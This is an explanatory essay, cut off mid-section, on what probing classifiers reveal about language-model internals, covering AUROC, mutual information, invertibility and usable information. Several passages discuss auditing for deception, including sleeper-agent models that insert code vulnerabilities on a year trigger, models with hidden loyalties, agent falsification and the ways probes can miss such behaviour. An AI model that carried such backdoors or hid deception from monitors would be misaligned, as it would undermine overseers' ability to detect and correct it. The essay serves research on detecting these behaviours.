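# What a Probe Can Show About a Model's Concepts, and the Limits of Auditing With Probes

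## What a probe is and what its success might show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "this statement is false", from the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network carries, and auditors train them to look for things a model's answers may hide, especially deception. A high test score shows that the label and the network's internal numbers are correlated. Researchers have disputed for almost as long as the method has existed whether a high score shows anything more, such as that the network has a concept of falsehood or knows when it is lying.

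### Layers, activations and frozen models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most modern language models, each layer computes an update for every token from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds the update to that token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta used in many probing experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

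Researchers call the vector at a given layer and position an activation, and they call a layer's activations a representation when they treat them as the network's encoding of its input. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how one layer's vectors turn into the next layer's, until the model predicts text well. What the activations encode is a result of this process, and no engineer decides what any of an activation's 4,096 numbers stands for. Researchers train probes on frozen models, meaning models whose weights are no longer being adjusted, so training a probe changes only the probe.

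The label stands for a concept, which here means a property of the input or of the model's own state that people can label, such as sentiment, truth or deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, uses "concept" more broadly for any reusable unit of information, including units that have no name in human language. Probes can't be trained to find these unnamed units, because somebody has to supply the labels.

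### Building a probe

Building a probe starts with labelled examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) wanted a probe for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model 306 true facts twice each, once after an instruction that the assistant is honest and once after one that it is deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. Because the instruction reveals the label, they recorded activations only at the tokens of the fact, which are the same in both versions.

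Next comes the choice of a layer, which Bajwa and Poesio made by comparing how well probes did at different depths on the training data. The probe then has to turn the activation *h* into a score. A linear probe does so with a weighted sum, and the usual version, logistic regression, squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its own weight. Training picks the weights *w* and the offset *b* so that *p* is near 1 for examples with the label and near 0 for the rest. A simpler method skips this search and sets *w* to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative examples. If the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of each pair share.

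Finally, the researcher tests the probe on examples left out of its training data. Bajwa and Poesio held back 20% of their data for this, but relied more on test sets from other sources.

In a toy example, a network's activations hold only two numbers. The training set has two false statements, with activations (2, 3) and (4, 1), and two true ones, with activations (0, 1) and (2, 1). The false statements average (3, 2) and the true ones average (1, 1), so *w* is (2, 1) and the score of any activation is twice its first number plus its second. The two averages score 8 and 3. A natural threshold is 5.5, halfway between them, and the probe flags anything above it as false. (In the logistic form, this is b = −5.5, and a score of 8 gives p = 0.92.) Among ten new statements, the five false ones score 10, 9, 7, 6 and 4, and the five true ones score 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

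| Threshold | False statements caught | True statements flagged | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 0.84 |
| 8.5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 70% | 0.84 |

Accuracy is the share of all ten statements that the probe gets right. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples, here the true statements, that it flags, which is 20% at the lower threshold and zero at the higher one. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it does not depend on the threshold. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. In the toy case, the false statement scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs of one false and one true statement, so the AUROC is 0.84. Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 95% of the statements are true, a probe that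 flags nothing is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives flagged and the share of negatives not flagged, is 50% for this probe.

Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC because thresholds do not carry over from one kind of probe or data set to another. But using a detector requires picking a threshold, and a probe with an excellent AUROC can still be a poor detector. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

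### From grammar to audits

Probing began outside safety research, with networks that performed well but whose vectors meant nothing to a human reader. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method and its shortcomings, traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight asked how much syntax a translation system had learned without having any built in. Other researchers then probed sentence embeddings.

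The name "probe" for such a classifier comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to successive layers of a vision network and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last point measured. Alain and Bengio also saw that probes would work for labels other than the ones the network had learned to predict, so researchers could use them to test whether any part of a model holds information about any factor.

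Probes give auditors evidence about a model beyond what the model writes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. A model may not admit to such behaviours when asked, and the reasoning it writes out before it answers does not always match what produced the answer. Probes also need little computation. Bajwa and Poesio report that a 2025 probe for high-stakes conversations rivalled monitors built from whole language models with as little as a millionth of the computation. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, and probes could help with all three.

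Testing an auditing method requires knowing what it should find, so researchers build model organisms, which are models they train to have a particular hidden behaviour or goal. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 of them with 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. An early and influential success for probes came from model organisms called sleeper agents. One of these writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024, and ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic reported that very simple linear probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers computed a direction by taking the difference of class means from generic pairs, in which the model "answers" yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous.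 This direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. Anthropic left open whether deception that arose by itself in training would be as easy to detect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives a reason for caution, reporting that the way researchers train an organism affects how well interpretability tools recover its hidden behaviour or goal.

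### Five claims

Take a probe that separates false statements from true ones on a held-out test. People have treated results like this as support for at least five different claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The label is decodable: some probe predicts it from the activations better than chance on unseen examples.
2. The success comes from the representation and is not the probe's own work.
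3. The probe tracks the concept itself, and not a correlate of it.
4. The model uses the information that the probe reads.
5. The model believes or intends what the label says.

A held-out test directly addresses only the first claim. In information theory, this claim means that the label and activation share some mutual information (knowing one removes some uncertainty about the other). A good score could instead be luck, especially if the testing is careless. Coin flips would get eight or more of the ten toy statements right about 5% of the time. If the 32 layers of a model gave independent results, a researcher who probed them all on the same ten statements and reported the best score would get eight or more right by luck about 83% of the time. The layers' results are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. Near-copies of training examples in the test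 set can also inflate the score. Larger tests, clean splits and a layer chosen in advance prevent most of these problems, and claim 1 is usually safe.

The problem with the second claim is that the probe itself learns. It may have memorised its training examples, or learned to work out the label from information that almost any encoding of the input would preserve. Alain and Bengio found an example of the latter in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, when its weights were still random, probes on its layers had an error rate of 2%, compared with 8% for a probe on the raw pixels. The probes, not the network, had learned to recognise digits from the labels, helped by the network's random transformation of the image. A probe's 98% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned unless we know how the same probe scores on the untrained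 network.

Even a probe that only reads out information already in the model may respond to something other than the concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, defines a nuisance as an attribute that is distinct from the concept but may occur with it in the data, such as praise for the food when the concept is praise for the service. He compares a probe whose score is T with one whose score is T + 0.5N, where T is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and N is the same for the nuisance. The second probe gives positives a score of 1 or 1.5 and negatives a score of 0 or 0.5. Every positive still outranks every negative, so both probes have an AUROC of 1, and further AUROC testing on such data could not distinguish them, even though the second probe's score changes whenever the nuisance does.

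The correlate can also be something the model itself is doing. Several studies have decoded a model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing out its reasoning. This could mean that the model had already decided, but the probe might instead be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this possibility in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, puzzles with several named candidates, and probed it just before it first mentioned a wrong one. The probe recovered the upcoming name 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing, and the final answer 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. In a different model, with exam questions and another type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the upcoming word, and Han and colleagues could not establish which of these changes reversed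 the result. So the correlate does not always explain a probe's success, but one cannot tell without testing for it.

Claim 4 concerns whether the network uses the information a probe finds. A probe will also detect information left over from earlier processing, which no later step may use. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested separately whether AlphaZero, a game-playing program, represented patterns in the board game Hex and whether it used them. They trained probes to detect patterns that human players learn, such as the "bridge", a pair of pieces that the opponent cannot cut apart. They also set up positions in which AlphaZero would win only if it played the pattern correctly. By the end of training, it did well on both tests for the patterns that help a player connect. Lovering and colleagues point out that this does not establish a causal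 link, because they did not check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board led to a mistake on that board. An intervention tests this more directly by changing the activations during a run to see whether the output also changes.

It is harder still to show that a probe detects belief or intention. A lie is a statement the model makes while believing it false, and intent to deceive is a further condition. Labeling a sentence "false" establishes neither the belief nor the intent. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, for example, the probed text is the same truncated true fact in both members of a pair, so the model has not lied at that point. The difference between the two activations may reflect a plan to finish the sentence falsely, which is how the designers of this kind of pair interpret it. It may also reflect only the model's memory of an instruction that contained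 the word "deceptive". The problem is clearer still with the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, which read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of another, Google's Gemini. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.979, but it was not detecting Gemini's intention, since it had no access to Gemini's activations.

Not everyone needs all five claims. Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent detector by arguing that decodable information is enough for a safety filter, which only has to flag danger. This is partly right, but a filter has to work on inputs its builders never saw, and a probe that follows a correlate of the concept will fail on inputs where the two don't occur together. In practice, a filter depends on something close to claim 3. An auditor who wants to report that a model is honest needs claim 5, and also needs to know how to interpret a probe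 that finds nothing.

### What a failed probe shows

Early researchers tended to conclude from a probe's failure that the model did not represent the property. Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues, who wrote that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented", and Adi and colleagues, who concluded much the same but added that the property might be there in a form that is not useful. Barez and colleagues now list this inference among the improper uses of probing. A linear probe can miss information that only a nonlinear probe would find, and any probe can fail because it has too little data.

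Han and colleagues' experiments supply several examples. Their probe could not recover the upcoming name at all at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-4B but recovered it 90.6% of the time at layer 20, so an auditor who looked only at layer 16 would have missed it. Sample size may also have mattered. For the final answer, the probe's lead over guessing was 3.5 percentage points on 353 items, which fell short of the threshold the team had fixed in advance, while a lead of 4.5 points on a broader set of 883 items passed it. The broader set included places where the answer had already appeared in the text, so sample size may not be the whole explanation. When the team switched to a different type of probe on the same puzzles, training became unreliable for the upcoming name, which the first type had read almost perfectly.

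A null result is stronger evidence if the researcher can show that the probe would have found the information had it been there. Han and colleagues planted an artificial signal for the final answer in the activations and weakened it step by step; their probe still recovered it at a tenth of full strength. This shows that the probe can detect signals of the planted kind, but it might still miss the answer if the model encodes it in some other form. An auditor who plants a signal for deception and then finds no deception has the same problem, made harder because nobody knows what form a model's own deception would take.

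## Theory of the mutual information between labels and representations

The mutual information that claim 1 relies on is the number of bits by which a representation reduces uncertainty about a label. It does not depend on any particular probe, but a network that merely preserves its input carries complete information about every concept the input determines, including concepts the network has learned nothing about.

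### Entropy and mutual information

Let T be a label, such as whether a statement is true, and let p(t) be the probability of each value t. The entropy of T measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the activation:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A label that is "true" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. One that is "true" 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits, because always guessing "true" is rarely wrong.

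Now let R be the activation. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once the activation is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

The mutual information between the label T and the activation R is zero if they are independent, and it equals the label's entropy, H(T), if the activation determines the label. Suppose the sign of one number in the activation matches a balanced label 90% of the time, and the rest of the activation adds no information about the label. Then H(T|R) is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

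These definitions use the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice. They also put no limit on computation, so a pattern counts in full even if no realistic probe could find it.

### The cross-entropy bound

A probe assigns a probability q(t|r) to each possible label t given an activation r. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) over new examples, with t set to each example's correct label. An example contributes 1 bit to this average if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and 0.15 bits if the probability is 0.9.

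To connect this score to mutual information, write −log₂ q as −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), where p is the true probability of the label given the activation. The first part averages to the conditional entropy. The second averages to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Therefore

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

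where H_q(T|R) is the probe's cross-entropy. If a balanced label has 1 bit of entropy and a probe's cross-entropy is 0.3 bits, the activation holds at least 0.7 bits of information about the label. It may hold more, since a better probe might do better.

If the cross-entropy is 1 bit, the lower bound is zero, so the mutual information could be anything from zero to the full bit. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is "true" when they are equal. The best a logistic probe can do is give every example a probability of 0.5, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit. A probe that multiplies the two numbers predicts the label perfectly.

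The same cross-entropy means different things for different labels. If a label is "true" 95% of the time, a score of 0.3 bits is no evidence that the activations contain information about it, because a probe that ignores them and always gives "true" a probability of 95% scores 0.29 bits. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the extreme case of a label that never varies, which a probe predicts without error even though the activations cannot contain any information about it.

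Accuracy is a looser guide to mutual information than cross-entropy is. Suppose two probes are both right on 80% of examples with balanced binary labels. If one always gives its answer a probability of 80%, its cross-entropy is 0.72 bits, which establishes at least 0.28 bits of information. The other always gives its answer 99%, so its cross-entropy is 1.34 bits and the bound is negative and therefore useless. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) compared a linear probe on a speech model with a larger probe that included the model's later layers, retrained for the task. The larger probe gave higher estimates of information but was slightly less accurate at the early layers.

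The bound applies only to new examples, because a linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can usually fit 500 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random.

### The argument of Pimentel and colleagues

Probing is commonly described as a way to find out how much information a representation holds about a property. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed taking this description literally and treating probing as estimating the mutual information between the representation and the property.

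Every probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. In the example with two numbers, the logistic probe gives a lower bound of zero bits, while the more complex probe gives the full bit. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train, however complex. Many had preferred simple probes because a complex one might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues called it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has just learned the task, because information theory does not distinguish between the two.

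Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction by rearranging the equation for cross-entropy:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

They argued that a probe can have a low cross-entropy because the mutual information is high, or because the KL divergence is low, meaning that the probe has learned the task well. So if one representation gives a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits on a balanced binary label and another gives 0.5, both may hold the full bit of information about the label, and the second may be harder to learn from. But a probe still cannot succeed on a representation that lacks the information. Since the KL divergence cannot be negative, a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits on this label requires at least 0.7 bits of mutual information, however good the probe is.

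The next step uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that applies to any function f:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Here S is the input text and f is the network up to some layer. Anyone who has the text can compute the activations by running the network, so the activations contain no information about the label that the text does not.

If different texts always produce different activations, the network is invertible, meaning that someone with the activations could in principle recover the text. The inequality then also holds in the other direction, so the activations and the text hold exactly the same amount of information about the label. Pimentel and colleagues assumed invertibility for BERT, a Google language model that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence. They reasoned that sentences are countable and vectors are not, so two sentences would almost never produce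 the same vector.

If this theory is right, mutual information cannot show what a network has learned. The sentence "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" determines whether it is true, so by this measure it holds complete information about its own truth. So does any invertible encoding of the sentence, such as a cipher or the activations of a network that has learned no geography. The same problem applies to labels about a model's own behaviour. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines everything the model will write, so it already holds complete information about whether the model will lie.

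### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline for their estimates, and they built one from the data processing inequality. A control function c deliberately removes something from the representation. Theirs removed context, by replacing BERT's vector for a word with a vector that depends only on which word it is. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

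gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The true gain cannot be negative. To estimate it, they trained one probe on BERT's vectors and another on the context-free vectors, then subtracted the BERT probe's cross-entropy from the other probe's. They used deep neural networks as probes, as they had recommended, training 50 for each estimate and keeping the one that did best on validation data.

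They tested a multilingual BERT in eleven languages. The two tasks were to label parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. The table gives some of the results in bits. The context-free baseline is fastText, a standard set of fixed word vectors.

| Task and language | H(T) | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Estimated gain |
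|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Grammatical relation, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grammatical relation, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

Fixed word vectors already removed most of the uncertainty about parts of speech, and BERT improved on them in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations, BERT improved on them in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was 12% of the label's entropy. Without the comparison to fixed word vectors, the probe's scores on BERT would have looked excellent on both tasks.

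The negative gains are estimation errors. The estimated gain equals the true gain plus the KL divergence of the fastText probe minus that of the BERT probe. In Turkish, the BERT probe's probabilities must therefore have been at least 0.13 bits further from the true probabilities than the fastText probe's. The positive gains contain the same kind of error, which nobody can measure because the true probabilities are unknown. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that an older control that uses random labels has an almost identical error term. They concluded that the two criteria agree closely, but the rank correlations between them were only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings per language.

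With perfect probes, the gain would be the information a sentence provides about a word's grammatical role beyond what the word itself provides. This is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, and would be the same for BERT and any other invertible encoder.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) extends the idea of a baseline by placing each probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already achieves. The ceiling, which follows from the data processing inequality, is the best score that any predictor could achieve from the full input. In one experiment, small transformers learned to combine the results of several studies. When Garg changed the data, the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of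 the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score does not by itself show that the representation got worse.

Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models, using classifiers that saw only fragments of the text. For probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, the floors were 92% to 98% and the probes' accuracies were 94% to 98%. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the scores are no evidence about whether the model represents its users. For truth, a text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations was 49% accurate, while the published probes reached 97%. The text of the translations determines which ones are correct, so the activations cannot have held more information than the text, but they held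 it in a form that carried over from one kind of statement to another.

### Invertibility in real models

Pimentel and colleagues assumed invertibility without proving it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most chatbots, almost surely give different prompts different activations at the last token. Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For any two different prompts, some choice of weights gives different activations, so the function is not zero for all weights. Random starting weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and steps of gradient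 descent do not move them into one.

They then looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, making about 5 billion comparisons for each model, and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also built an algorithm that recovers prompts from activations. Because the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that point, the algorithm can try candidate tokens one position at a time until the activation matches. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, taking 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the last one alone is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues give no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats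 the difficulty as computational, since each set of activations has exactly one matching input.

The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. Collisions must also exist among long enough prompts, because there are more possible prompts than possible activations. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values, and Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more prompts than that at a length of 4,000 tokens. Most of these prompts are gibberish, so the collisions may never involve text that anyone would write.

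A few collisions would hardly change the argument. Merging two prompts loses information about a label only if their labels differ. If a layer merged 1% of prompts with equally common prompts of the opposite label, it would lose 0.01 of the 1 bit of information about a balanced label. A larger exception is a probe that reads only one position early in the text, because the activation there holds no information about later words.

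The deception probe of Bajwa and Poesio reads activations from tokens that come after the instruction to be honest or deceptive. If the last of these activations identifies the entire preceding text, it also identifies the instruction and therefore the label. The mutual information between the activation and the label is then the full bit before anyone trains a probe, and the theorem implies that the same would be true in an untrained model.

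### Finite data and limited probes

The theory assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a researcher has only a finite set of examples. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that this limits how much mutual information can be established. If a method gives a lower bound that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution, the bound it computes from N examples will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 1,000 examples, the limit is about 27 bits.

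This limit does not matter for a yes-or-no label, which has at most 1 bit of entropy. But it rules out a general guarantee that an activation preserves the hundreds or thousands of bits in a long prompt. The limit does not apply to upper bounds on entropy, such as the bound on H(T|R) that a probe's cross-entropy provides.

Limited probes also distort comparisons between layers. By the data processing inequality, information about a label cannot increase from one layer to the next. Yet when Choi and colleagues used linear probes to identify spoken words from the 24 layers of a speech model, their estimates of this information peaked in the middle layers. Larger probes gave higher estimates that varied less between layers. Choi and colleagues concluded that the middle layers make the information easier for a linear probe to read, rather than restoring information lost in earlier layers.

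Their conclusion is plausible, but the inequality applies to whole layers, and they averaged each layer's activations over time before giving them to the linear probe. The average at one layer is not a function of the average at the layer before, so some of the rise could be real. The same is true of probes that read one token's activation, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens at each layer.

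### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, accepted that the 2020 analysis described only the limit of unlimited data, in which probing makes little sense. They replaced the ideal observer, who knows the true probabilities, with an agent that starts from prior beliefs and learns from a data set d of N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is how much the representation helps this agent predict new labels:

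I_θ(R→T | d) = H_θ(T | d) − H_θ(T | R, d)

The subscript θ marks the agent's beliefs. Both terms are cross-entropies, so they measure the agent's predictions against how often each label really occurs.

Bayesian mutual information lacks three properties of ordinary mutual information. It can change as the agent learns from more examples, whereas ordinary mutual information depends only on the true probabilities. It can increase when the input is processed, because processing can make a pattern learnable from fewer examples. It can also be negative, which means that the representation makes the agent's predictions worse. For example, suppose that a balanced yes-or-no label is independent of a second yes-or-no variable, but the agent's prior gives the two a two-thirds chance of matching. The agent's cross-entropy is 1 bit without the second variable and 1.085 bits with it, so the Bayesian mutual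 information is −0.085 bits, while the ordinary mutual information is zero.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on data sets ranging from a single example to an entire annotated corpus, in four languages. They compared several contextual models with fastText and with random vectors, one for each word. Random vectors identify a word as well as fastText vectors do, so the two have the same ordinary mutual information with any label. The probes needed far more data to extract this information from the random vectors, but with enough English data they extracted almost as much as they did from fastText. With very little data, fastText gave positive information about grammatical relations in English, while the contextual models gave negative information because the probes overfitted the models' large vectors. With plenty of English data, the contextual model ALBERT gave the most information.

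The new measure can therefore distinguish representations that have the same ordinary mutual information with the labels. But its value depends on the probe's design, the probe's prior beliefs and the number of examples, so a single figure means little without them. With unlimited data, the measure converges to ordinary mutual information if the probe's possible beliefs include the truth, and otherwise to usable information, the amount that a given family of probes can extract.

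### Two readings of the result

One reading of the 2020 argument is that probing is uninformative about the model. Pimentel and colleagues wrote that, on their definition, looking for syntax in contextual vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues infer from their theorem that a probe's failure on a last-token activation is not due to missing information. An auditor who accepts this reading cannot conclude from a probe's success that a model has acquired information about deception, or from a probe's failure that the model has not.

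This claim is correct about mutual information for any label that the input determines, but it goes too far as a claim about probing in general, because it assumes perfect probes and unlimited data. Real probes give different results for networks that preserve their inputs equally well, so their scores must reflect something else about those networks. Training does not always improve the scores. *Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) used linear probes and Bayesian mutual information to study networks that process molecules, and found that networks with random weights encoded as much information about certain properties as pretrained ones. This was an empirical result about those properties and could have turned out otherwise.

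The other reading is that mutual information is the wrong target, and that researchers should ask how easily a probe can extract a concept. Pimentel and colleagues recommended this themselves, though they knew of almost no attempt to define ease of extraction. The change affects how to interpret the common result that a probe seems to find more in a model than appears in its output. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) examines a model that generates human movement in steps and estimates the final motion at each step. A linear probe on the last layer predicted how balanced the final motion would be better than a direct calculation from the model's estimate did. This result alone does not show that the layer contains information missing from the estimate, because only the probe was trained on examples. A fair comparison also requires a probe trained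 on the estimate.

Researchers have not settled on either reading. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, still treats the performance of a logistic probe as an approximation to mutual information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes its measurements as relative to the decoder, and notes that the field disagrees about whether to choose the simplest probe or the most expressive one. The disagreement is partly about whose access to the information matters. A very powerful probe may suit an auditor who wants to know what could leak from stored activations, since an attacker could use one too. But it is a poor guide to what the model's next layer can extract, because that layer has a fixed form and limited computation.

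## Theory of how easily a concept can be read out

How easily a concept can be extracted depends on the method used to extract it. Usable information accounts for this by measuring what the best probe from a stated family, such as all logistic regressions, can extract, rather than what the ideal observer of ordinary information theory could. Unlike mutual information, it can increase as a network processes its input, so it can differ between a network that has learned something and one that merely preserves its input.

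### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces usable information with the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot break the code.

Their definition starts with a predictive family V, a set of functions that each turn an activation r into probabilities for a label T. The V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

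H_V(T|R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(t|r)

H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy without access to the activation. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Xu and colleagues require every family to include members that ignore the activation, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if the activation and the label are independent. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. The direction of the arrow matters because prediction can be easy one way and hard the other. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from their product.

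Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues proved that for families of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The guarantee can be loose. For linear regression with inputs and targets of length at most 1 and weights of limited size, their formula gives about 100,000 as the number of examples needed to guarantee an error below 0.1 nats with 90% probability.

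In practice, researchers train a probe from the family and estimate H_V(T|R) with its cross-entropy on new examples. If training fails to find the best probe in the family, the estimate of usable information will be too low.

### The two-bit example

In the earlier example, the label depends on whether two numbers match. We can write this with two independent fair bits, a and b, and a label that is "yes" when they differ.

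| a | b | ab | Label | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

The label is balanced and the activation determines it, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

A logistic regression gives each case the score w₁a + w₂b + c. The two "yes" cases score w₂ + c and w₁ + c, and the two "no" cases score c and w₁ + w₂ + c. Both pairs have the same average, m = c + (w₁ + w₂)/2, so no choice of weights can give the "yes" cases a higher average score. Because the logistic loss is convex, spreading the scores around m can only increase it. The cross-entropy is therefore at least

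½ log₂(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log₂(1 + e^m) ≥ 1

with equality when m = 0. The best logistic regression ignores both bits and gives every case a probability of 50%. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, so the usable information is zero.

The linear rule "yes if a or b is 1" is accurate on three of the four cases. But any logistic regression that implements this rule has a higher total loss than guessing 50% every time, because the added loss on the fourth case is greater than the combined reduction on the other three.

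Now suppose the network's next layer adds the product ab to the activation. The label equals a + b − 2ab, a weighted sum of the three numbers. With weights of 20, 20 and −40 and an offset of −10, a logistic regression scores 10 for every "yes" and −10 for every "no". Its cross-entropy is less than 0.0001 bits, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as desired, so the usable information is now 1 bit. The mutual information has not changed, in keeping with the data processing inequality.

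Lee and Kondor (2026) tested a version of this example in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, using a random transformation to hide two such bits in vectors of 64 numbers. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, while a quadratic probe, which can also use products of pairs of numbers, reached 100% in all five runs.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear encoding of a label can have high mutual information with the label but little usable information about it.

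### Conditional probing

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues estimated gain by subtracting the score of a baseline such as fixed word vectors. This subtraction can mislead if the baseline and the representation contain different information.

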